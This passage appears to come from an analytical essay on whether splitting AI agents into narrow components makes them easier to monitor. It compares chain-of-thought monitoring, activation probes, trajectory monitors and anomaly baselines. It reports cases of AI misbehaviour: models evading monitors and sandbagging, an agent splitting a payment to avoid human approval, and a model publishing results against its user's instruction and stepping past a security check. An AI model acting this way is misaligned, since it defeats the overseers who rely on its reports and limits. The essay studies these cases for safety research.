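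For routine work, a designer can also avoid the problem by fixing the sequence of components in advance, as in the original invoice system, which has no orchestrator. Where an orchestrator is necessary, a monitor can at least read the instructions it sends to the other components, whereas a single agent may form the same subgoals without writing them down. So the orchestrator is a good reason to reject the idea that a system of narrow parts is itself narrow, but a weaker reason to prefer a single agent.

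### What splitting costs in performance

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one team design, the agents worked without contact and a final step joined their answers. In another, they reported to an orchestrator, and in a third they debated as equals. A hybrid design had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct contact between agents. The researchers gave every design the same tools and instructions and matched their total computing budgets.

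The results for the orchestrator design, which is closest to the systems discussed here, varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Single agent: success rate | Orchestrator and sub-agents: success rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
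| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory news, another can study company filings and a third can look at operations before their findings are combined. The Minecraft tasks involve making objects in steps that depend on each other. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made it. The team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. Every team design did worse than the single agent on these tasks, by 39% to 70%.

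Teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and team designs, though this average leaves out most of the useful detail. Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's cases, which matters because newer models are passing that mark on more tasks. The exact threshold is somewhat uncertain, because two of the six benchmarks used only 20 cases each, and the statistical relationship behind it weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks.

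Teams also took more steps. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the orchestrator design averaged 27.7, with almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). Extra turns give a monitor more to read and more chances to raise a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per turn, with independent errors, about 0.7% of normal single-agent runs would trigger a false alarm, compared with 2.7% of the orchestrator's. A narrow baseline would have to cut the false positive rate per turn by almost three quarters to make up the difference.

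The study reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents working without contact and 4.4 for those with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra computation results from coordination failures, so they don't show that the first kind of team makes 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of task failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The orchestrator did help with some kinds of error. Agents forgot earlier information in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Coordination failures, which a single agent can't have, appeared in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% with the hybrid.

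In one of their smaller experiments, on web research, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator beat teams with weak sub-agents and a strong orchestrator in all three model families. A developer might therefore be able to give the coordinating job to a weaker model that is less able to scheme or evade a monitor. But mixing strong and weak models under an orchestrator was usually less accurate than using strong models throughout.

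Equal budgets matter in these comparisons because five agents get five attempts at a problem, and a single agent might do as well with the same number. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra attempts. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate answers 74.7%. Across the audit, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that had several attempts or a matched budget. Many of the teams were debates between similar agents, so this is only indirect evidence about components with different jobs.

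In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with teams organized more like a pipeline, using questions whose answers require several linked facts. The single agent and the team had the same total number of "thinking tokens", the units of text a model produces while reasoning. In the main team design, a planner split the question into steps, and each step received an equal share of the budget. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the pipeline 37.6%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the pipeline led by 36.4% to 29.0%. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. They also found that Google's Gemini models did not follow the budgets reliably, which could inflate the teams' scores.

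Their explanation is that messages lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message that an agent writes from that context. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises. Suppose a supplier has written "second copy, already paid" in the margin of an invoice. If the invoice reader passes on only the supplier, items, amount and account, no later component can recover the note. The system can then pay the bill twice because of the limits on information that Drexler values for safety.

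The inequality applies to an ideal reader, but real models often overlook things in long or cluttered material. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can then outperform a single model, if it filters the material well enough for each member to use more of what matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that communication can bring in new information only if the agents start with different evidence, and that they must then use it properly. In one of his experiments, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a four-choice question and did worse than random guessing.

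Studies disagree on whether teams of models outperform repeated attempts by one model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested teams on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. Repeated attempts by one model peaked at 68.7%, debate at 70.0%, and a layered combination of five models at 71.4%. On the same benchmark, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points behind repeated attempts that used the same amount of computation. Differences this small probably depend on the models and settings, so neither result supports a general rule.

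Letting software design the team doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that automatically designed teams consistently did worse than repeated attempts by a single model, despite costing up to ten times as much. They attribute this to designs that add complexity but nothing useful. Larger teams also need more computation in total. In tests on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use kept rising beyond that.

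Most of these experiments gave general models different roles, and Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools. The results are weaker evidence about components with their own training and permissions, which might do better at their particular jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, considers splitting most defensible where the parts differ, for instance in permissions, models, owners or independently verifiable expertise. By that standard, the invoice company has a good reason to keep the power to make payments in a separate component. It has less reason to separate reading an invoice from matching it to an order. That hand-over would give the monitor one more record but might lose the note in the margin.

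## The case for monitoring a general model as it is

A company could also leave its general-purpose agent whole and focus on monitoring it. A monitor can read the agent's written reasoning, its internal activity, or a record of everything it does. The company then avoids the extra coordination and lost information that come with dividing the work among several components.

The main attraction of a single agent is its one continuous record. Suppose the company requires a person to approve any payment above €5,000, and a supplier sends an invoice for €9,800 on a Friday with a note in which they ask for payment that day. The agent writes in its reasoning that approval would take until Monday, then makes two payments of €4,900. Each payment is within the limit, and the company does owe the money. A monitor with the whole record can see the supplier's note, the agent's reason and both payments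 together. In the five-part version, the note might appear only in the invoice reader's log, while a monitor on the payment component would see two ordinary payments to a known supplier.

An operator can recover some of this by attaching the invoice number to every message and joining the five logs. The joined log contains every action, but it contains no explanation of the whole job if no component considered the job as a whole. A single agent's record can also be fragmented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that some requests from outside software carry no lasting identifier. The company's monitor still checks each of these requests, but it can't join them into a trajectory or pause the conversation automatically. A continuous record therefore depends on good logging as well as having one agent.

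### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a second language model, reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. It needs the user's request and a description of what would count as misbehaviour, but not a baseline or a list of known faults.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why this might work. The first is that models have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, which produces text one token at a time. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes something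 down and reads it back.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of reasoning. A plan that needs 1,000 steps in sequence then takes at least ten passes, so the model has to write something down at least nine times along the way:

minimum number of written hand-overs = (steps in sequence / layers) − 1

The other reason is that models often write out reasoning from habit, even when they could have done it silently. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. They report no new measurements themselves, but cite Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a monitor could catch more misbehaviour by reading reasoning than by watching actions alone.

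A model might write something so incriminating because developers usually reward only its final answer. If they start to reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. Casper and Mindermann warn that training a system on a monitor's output can make the monitor less reliable, so developers can't freely use its alarms to correct the model. They also describe models that gave a logical argument for an answer they had chosen because of a hint, such as the correct option always being "B".

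An operator can monitor a component in the same way, but the argument from necessity is weaker. If a designer divides the 1,000-step job into ten jobs of 100 steps, none of the ten models has to write down any reasoning. The messages between them carry the intermediate results instead. If those messages contain only a supplier, items, an amount and an account, the monitor gets the results without the reasons. A short task also leaves less room for an elaborate plan, so the monitor may have less to find.

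### A newer model that is harder to read

Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile and listed several ways to lose it, including more intensive training on final answers, direct pressure on the reasoning, and new designs that let models reason without words. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in the accompanying *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

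OpenAI measured this by giving monitors different parts of the record. One monitor saw only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and a third saw everything. In some tests, researchers planted a hint and asked the monitor whether it had influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor had to judge whether the model had cheated on a coding task. The score combines both kinds of error:

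score = detection rate × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones scores 0.72.

Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions, and generally did better when the model wrote more. Astra tended to write less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. This explains most of its lower score. When both models wrote at length, the gap largely closed in several tests, but in a few Astra's reasoning was still less informative. Monitors with the full record generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to the monitors' mistakes on the older model and to Astra being clumsier, in one test, at hiding what it had done.

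Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this much control might be able to leave out whatever a monitor looks for. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. These tests are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do unprompted.

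The argument from necessity held up better. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, difficult maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on software. It almost always failed some problems that it usually solved when they were its only task. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If these findings are right, a harmful task that takes a lot of reasoning should still leave readable traces.

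But newer models can do more without writing anything down. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers more than once before it writes the next token. In the example with 100 layers, ten loops could complete all 1,000 steps without any written reasoning.

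Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. A standard would need a measure, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two that take few resources to compute. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text.

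When a model is harder to monitor, its safety record is also harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools and had its monitor grade what each model did. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Astra may well behave better, but a fall in the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 40% would also have halved the number of flags, with no change in behaviour. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are often obvious from the actions alone, so such a large drop is less likely for the worst cases.

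Overall, the evidence supports using chain-of-thought monitoring now but not relying on it for future models. OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would soon make it much less confident in its current monitors.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor that reads internal activity doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as its input the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies those numbers by learned weights and averages the result over all the tokens:

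score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of internal values at token j, and w is the list of weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The model already computes the internal values, so the probe adds very little computation.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google has put into public versions of Gemini. Training the probes required labelled examples of both harmful and harmless requests. The harmful ones included single questions and conversations that gradually became malicious. The harmless ones included ordinary traffic and innocent security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

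The researchers trained most of their probes only on short inputs, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. They also compared the probes with language models that read and judged the same prompts directly.

| Test | Simple averaging probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
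| False positive rate, innocent short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False positive rate, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Detection rate, short attack requests | 86.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Detection rate, attack requests in long prompts | 0.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Detection rate, attacks that develop over a conversation | 36.7% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate, requests that another model had disguised | 52.4% | 57.5% | 79.4% |

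The simple probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because averaging over all the tokens dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score 10 each, and everything else scores 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 500 tokens, but about 0.0006 in a prompt of 900,000. The improved probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless text outside that window doesn't lower the score.

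Taking the highest score risks false alarms on long prompts, because they contain more harmless text that could score highly. One of the other designs that Kramár and colleagues tried flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Probes trained directly on long prompts also worked well, but they were 22 times as expensive to train.

Even the improved probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms on a million ordinary short prompts, so it works better as a first filter than as an alarm that people check each time. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Their measure of overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible when attacks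 are rare, but a probe can score well under it and still miss two in five disguised requests.

OpenAI uses internal activity in a similar way for some high-risk uses of Astra. If a classifier detects a worrying pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check tests whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because patterns of activity differ between models.

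A probe needs access to the model's internal activity and examples of the harm it should detect, but no description of the user's particular task. Other methods learn only what normal internal activity looks like, so they need a baseline instead of examples of harm. Probes can run on components too. If all five components in the invoice system use the same foundation model, one probe might work for all of them, although the company would have to test it on each component's inputs. If the five models were trained separately, each would need its own probe. The components' short, fixed-format inputs should at least avoid the problem with long prompts.

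These results concern users' requests. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs, and a probe that detects a user's request for an attack may not detect a model's own decision to break a rule. Casper and Mindermann also say it is unclear how much practical value the more ambitious methods for understanding a model's internals add to simple ones.

### Following the whole sequence of actions

A monitor can also look at what a model does rather than what it might be thinking. Many safeguards judge one action at a time, which works poorly for an agent that runs for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case, it published results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only on an internal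 channel. In another, it took a series of steps to get past a security check, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor checks whether each action is allowed and what outcome the actions are leading towards. If the model appears to be bypassing an instruction or safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

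Judging the whole run should also help with false alarms, which add up when a monitor judges each action separately. At a rate of 0.1% per action, a run of 5,000 normal actions would almost certainly trigger at least one. A monitor that gives one verdict on the run has only one chance to be wrong, though that verdict is harder to reach. It also has much more to read. If it reread the full record after every step, a run of 5,000 steps would mean reading about 12.5 million steps in total:

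1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

Operators can save money by checking less often or reading summaries, but they may then react late or miss a detail. OpenAI says it monitors all tool use in its public deployment of Astra at "significant compute cost", except in one interface where Astra can't reason and use tools together. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action beforehand, so some harm can happen before it intervenes.

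To test its trajectory monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't report a detection rate or a false positive rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often, so false alarms were evidently a practical problem.

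The Astra tests provide some further evidence. OpenAI told the model to carry out hidden sabotage during ordinary coding work. Monitors that saw the actions did much better than those that saw only the reasoning, and a monitor designed for the test with access to the full record missed almost nothing. But OpenAI built that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The system it uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest priority, the level that pages its security team.

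Monitoring actions alone also works poorly when the harm is a job done badly. If an agent does weak safety research, its actions may look the same whether it made an honest mistake or held back on purpose. Its written reasoning could help distinguish the two, provided the agent still writes enough of it.

A trajectory monitor needs information about what the user asked for, what the user authorised and what each action does. If it runs on a single component, it gets only that component's part of the job and may lack the original request. An operator can instead join the logs of all the components and run one monitor over the whole system. Some anomaly detectors for multi-agent systems use joined logs like these.

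Narrow permissions reduce the need for such judgements, because a tripwire can stop a forbidden call whatever its purpose. A general-purpose agent has a legitimate use for almost every tool it holds, so its monitor has to infer the purpose of an action from its context. In either design, a simple rule can catch some cases. For example, a rule that adds up all the payments to a supplier over a week would catch the two payments of €4,900 without any need to read the system's reasoning, as long as somebody had thought to write the rule beforehand.

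## Does a narrow task make abnormal behaviour stand out?

An anomaly detector can catch a departure from normal only if it is large compared with ordinary variation. Suppose the invoice company's monitor counts the system's queries to the order database during each job. A routine invoice takes about 6 queries and a disputed one about 13. If a fraudulent email tricks the system into copying other suppliers' records while it handles a routine invoice, the count might rise to 10. A count of 10 would be very unusual for a routine invoice but ordinary across all the company's jobs.

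So a company can detect some abnormal behaviour with a narrow baseline that it would miss with a broad one. But it may not have to split up its agent to get a narrow baseline.

### How much a mixed baseline hides

Suppose the counts for any one task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for different tasks follow a bell curve of their own, with a standard deviation of 3. A monitor that pools all the tasks has to allow for both kinds of variation:

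pooled standard deviation = √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16

An anomaly adds 4 to the count, whatever the task, and the company accepts false alarms on 0.1% of normal jobs. On a bell curve, this puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If s is the standard deviation of normal counts and Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, then:

detection rate = P(Z > 3.09 − 4/s)

A monitor that covers one task has s = 1 and detects about 82% of anomalies. The pooled monitor has s = 3.16, so its threshold is 9.77 above the average, while a typical anomaly is still only 4 above the average. It detects about 3% of anomalies, mostly in tasks whose counts are normally high.

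The size of the gap depends on how much the tasks differ:

| Standard deviation of the task averages | Detection rate of the pooled monitor |
|---|---|
| 0 (all tasks alike) | 82% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 3% |

The monitor in the last row still has an AUROC of about 0.81, which again shows that AUROC is a poor guide to detection at a very low false positive rate.

A system with many components has many monitors, and each can raise a false alarm. If ten monitors run on every job and the company still wants false alarms on only 0.1% of jobs, each monitor can have a false positive rate of only about 0.01%. This raises the threshold to 3.72 and lowers detection from 82% to about 61%. That is still far better than the single pooled monitor's 3%, but the pooled monitor would do better than the ten narrow ones if the task averages had a standard deviation below about 0.64. The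 61% assumes that the whole anomaly appears in one component.

Detecting defects in images presents the same problem. Detectors designed for one kind of object lose a lot of accuracy when a single model has to cover many kinds, according to *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024). *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) tested detectors on small pictures of ten kinds of thing, counting five kinds as normal and the other five as anomalies. In one such test, earlier detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, and a new detector designed for mixed data reached 0.84. Some of the loss therefore came from using detectors designed for a single class, and a better detector recovered part of it without splitting the task.

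### A monitor that knows the task

The main objection to the argument for decomposition is that a general agent's monitor can use narrow baselines too. It only needs to know which task the agent is doing, so that it can subtract that task's average:

adjusted score = score − average for the current task

The adjusted scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor detects 82% of anomalies, just like the one-task monitor. If it gives one verdict per job, it even beats the ten component monitors. (If it checks ten stages of each job separately, it has to lower its false positive rate at each stage just as they do.)

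*Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a system in which a classifier first identifies the kind of object in a picture, and a detector then compares the picture only with normal examples of that kind. In simple cases this can match a single model that covers every kind, but storing and loading a separate baseline for each kind takes memory and adds complexity.

Separate baselines are much less useful without the label that identifies each job's task. *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* (2021) considers a system that has one detector per class but doesn't know which class a case belongs to, so it raises an alarm only if every detector classifies the case as abnormal. The paper offers a proof that one detector trained on the pooled data has a higher AUROC than this system. In the invoice example, a routine job with 10 queries would go undetected because some other task's detector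 would classify it as normal.

The label also has to be very reliable. Suppose the monitor assigns 1% of jobs to the wrong task, chosen at random. For those jobs it subtracts the wrong average, so their adjusted scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 4.36, and about 24% of them exceed the threshold even when nothing is wrong. The overall false positive rate more than triples, to 0.34%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the company has to raise the threshold from 3.09 to about 5.6, and detection collapses:

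| Jobs with the wrong task label | Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 0.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 6% |

Real labelling mistakes would probably do less damage, because a monitor is more likely to confuse two similar tasks than two very different ones. But the example shows why labels that are right 99% of the time may not be accurate enough when false alarms have to be rare.

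As far as baselines are concerned, I think the best argument for decomposition is that the monitor no longer has to guess which task is being done. A general agent may switch tasks several times in a run, and its monitor has to infer the current one from the user's request, the agent's actions or the agent's own description. An attacker who controls the agent may also control that description. If a payment component has its own credentials, those credentials identify its calls.

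Even then, the label identifies the component that did the work, which might be the wrong one for the job. If the orchestrator sends a disputed invoice to the component for routine invoices, the monitor will apply the wrong baseline. A company could also get much of the benefit without separate models by making a single agent open a new session with different credentials for each task. Decomposition helps an anomaly detector only if it supplies a more reliable label than the detector could get otherwise.

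### The experiment with Unix programs

Computer security researchers tested narrow baselines long before anyone built AI agents. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) monitored individual programs running on the Unix operating system. A program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call, to do things like open a file or start another program. A running program produces a long sequence of these calls.

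The researchers built a separate baseline for each program. For every type of call, they recorded which calls followed it one place later, two places later and so on, ignoring details such as file names. They then checked new sequences for pairs of calls missing from the record.

Their worked example has eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close. Suppose the monitor looks up to three places ahead, and a new sequence has "open" instead of "mmap" in fourth place. Four pairs are now unfamiliar. With L calls and a look-ahead of k places, the number of pairs to check is:

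k × (L − (k + 1)/2) = 3 × (8 − 2) = 18

The mismatch rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%.

Most of the tests used sendmail, a program that delivers email. To build its baseline, the researchers listed the ways normal use could vary, such as message length, forwarding and bounced mail, and wrote 112 messages to cover them. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries in the baseline. Nearly all the entries appeared within the first 3,000 calls. Forrest and colleagues estimated that the baseline covered about one in two million possible patterns, leaving many that would stand out as abnormal.

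They then compared other activity with sendmail's baseline. These are the results for sequences of six calls:

| Activity | Mismatches with sendmail's baseline |
|---|---|
| Normal web server | 4.8% |
| Normal file listing | 8.9% |
| Normal file transfer | 31.5% |
| Attack that made sendmail write to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system's error log, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
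| Two failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Harmless error that sent mail round in a loop | 1.8% |

The web server's normal behaviour differed from sendmail's baseline more than any of the attacks on sendmail did. A monitor that applied this baseline to both programs, with a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the web server, would have missed every attack in the table. This is similar to the calculation for the pooled monitor, although Forrest and colleagues did not report a test with one baseline for all programs.

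They also built a baseline for lpr, a printing program, and detected an attack on it with 1.4% mismatches. They say that lpr was even easier to distinguish from other programs than sendmail was, presumably because it is smaller and does less. This would be direct evidence that narrow tasks help, but they didn't publish the data, and two programs can differ in many ways besides size.

The 1996 experiment couldn't give a false alarm rate, because the researchers had kept adding normal behaviour to the baseline until all of it matched. A follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998), recorded two weeks of real printing on 77 computers at MIT. The researchers built the baseline from 700 of the 2,766 print jobs, tested it on the rest, and set the threshold just low enough to catch the one printing attack they had. About one job in 100 raised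 a false alarm, or two a day. Doubling the number of jobs in the baseline halved that rate.

Some of those alarms were useful. One job had failed to reach the printer, and another was so large that the computer ran out of space for its log. But a rate of 0.5% to 1% is five to ten times the rate in the example above, even though the program had about as narrow a task as a program can have. The threshold also came from a single attack, so Hofmeyr and colleagues hesitated to conclude much about how the method would do against several different attacks.

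Forrest and colleagues chose to monitor programs because each performs a limited function, whereas a person at a computer does many different things and changes habits over time. Earlier detectors had mostly monitored users. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) notes that critics often faulted these detectors for high false positive rates, because user behaviour is erratic. A general-purpose agent that answers emails in the morning and repairs software in the afternoon looks more like a user than like a printing program.

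An AI component may also be less regular than a printing program. The method worked partly because a program's code is fixed, so its system calls come from fixed places in that code. A language model can do the steps of a narrow job in a different order each time. Later work showed that attackers can sometimes disguise an attack as a normal sequence of calls, so a narrow baseline gives less protection against someone who knows what it contains.

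### Detectors for AI agents

Researchers have since applied similar ideas to agents that use language models. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns from the sequence of tools an agent calls and from what it sends to and receives from each tool. They tested it on two agents. One reads a patient's symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches a checklist for each. The other submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones.

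TraceAegis cuts each of an agent's runs into short units, based on which tools usually came before others in past runs and which were interchangeable. One unit is "find the symptoms, match them to a department, fetch the orthopaedics checklist". A language model then summarises the normal conditions for each unit, such as which symptoms lead to orthopaedics. A new run triggers an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions. Using short units helps because an agent may send a patient with a sore ankle and anxiety to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round, and a baseline of whole runs would need to include each order separately.

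The researchers compared this with asking language models directly whether a run was abnormal. They also tried TraceAegis without cutting runs into units. They scored each method with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The results for the hospital agent were:

| Language model | Asked directly: F1 | TraceAegis: F1 | TraceAegis without units: F1 |
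|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.499 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.756 |

Without the units, the rules became muddled. In one example, a single rule mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and left out the step of going to oncology. This suggests that narrow baselines matter a great deal. However, the version with GPT-OSS-120B was right only 42% of the time without units. That is worse than chance if the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, as the reported figures imply. A broad baseline should be less sensitive than a narrow one, but not worse than chance, so part of the drop probably reflects badly written rules.

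More importantly for the case for decomposition, Liu, Ruan and colleagues divided up the log and left the agents as they were, so they did not compare a narrow agent with a broad one. Their result supports the objection about task labels, because the monitor got its narrow baselines from an ordinary log. However, both agents followed fixed workflows, which must have made the units easier to find. An agent that plans each job from scratch might not repeat itself often enough for this method to work.

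In some abnormal runs, the purchasing agent wrongly sent a request for a service to the division that buys equipment, which processed it as usual. GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 13 of 150 abnormal runs in which the sequence of tools was familiar but the content was wrong. With TraceAegis, it caught 130 of these and all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence, so even a detector with good baselines had more trouble with misdirected work than with unfamiliar sequences.

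In another test, a technology company's security team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, they made it write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes to the agent's sequence of steps. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test. For the hospital and purchasing agents, the published figures for the two models in the table imply that TraceAegis flagged roughly 3% to 8% of normal runs. At that rate, a company that handles thousands of jobs a day would get too many false alarms to check.

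In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single monitor for many kinds of work. They started with correct trajectories from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. They then inserted a mistake into each one, such as a wrong tool call or a pointless loop, and had a language model continue from there. They used the resulting 63,484 trajectories, half of them faulty, to train and test the monitor, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. The monitor has to recognise bad behaviour across very different tasks, though it isn't strictly an anomaly detector because it learns from labelled faults.

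It had an F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the extra training. It also identified the faulty step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 53.8% of cases. No model without the extra training did so in more than 9.1%.

The researchers then trained a version without any of the simulated physical tasks and tested it on those tasks alone:

| Monitor | F1 on the simulated physical tasks | Faulty step correctly identified |
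|---|---|---|
| No special training | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Trained only on the other four domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Trained on all five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Experience of the particular domain barely improved detection, although it helped a lot with finding the faulty step. This suggests that a monitor doesn't always need a baseline for the specific task. A loop, for example, looks much the same in a kitchen task as in a spreadsheet task. But the faults were artificial, and a language model wrote what came after them, so the monitor may have learned to recognise traces of that process that also appear in the unfamiliar domain. Detecting a copied supplier record or a payment to the wrong account may depend much more on knowing what is normal for the job.

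Liu, Zhang and colleagues varied the monitor's training data but not how broad the agent was, so their study also doesn't show whether narrow agents are easier to monitor. The monitor's accuracy is also far below what a company would need if only one job in a thousand went wrong.

The third study is a warning about components that behave very regularly. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an early version of a system that audits invoices and other financial documents. The system had separate stages for tasks such as extracting information and comparing documents. They made 120 sets of documents for fictional companies and put one error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date, into each of 100 sets. They also ran a clean version of each of those 100 sets, for a total of 220 runs.

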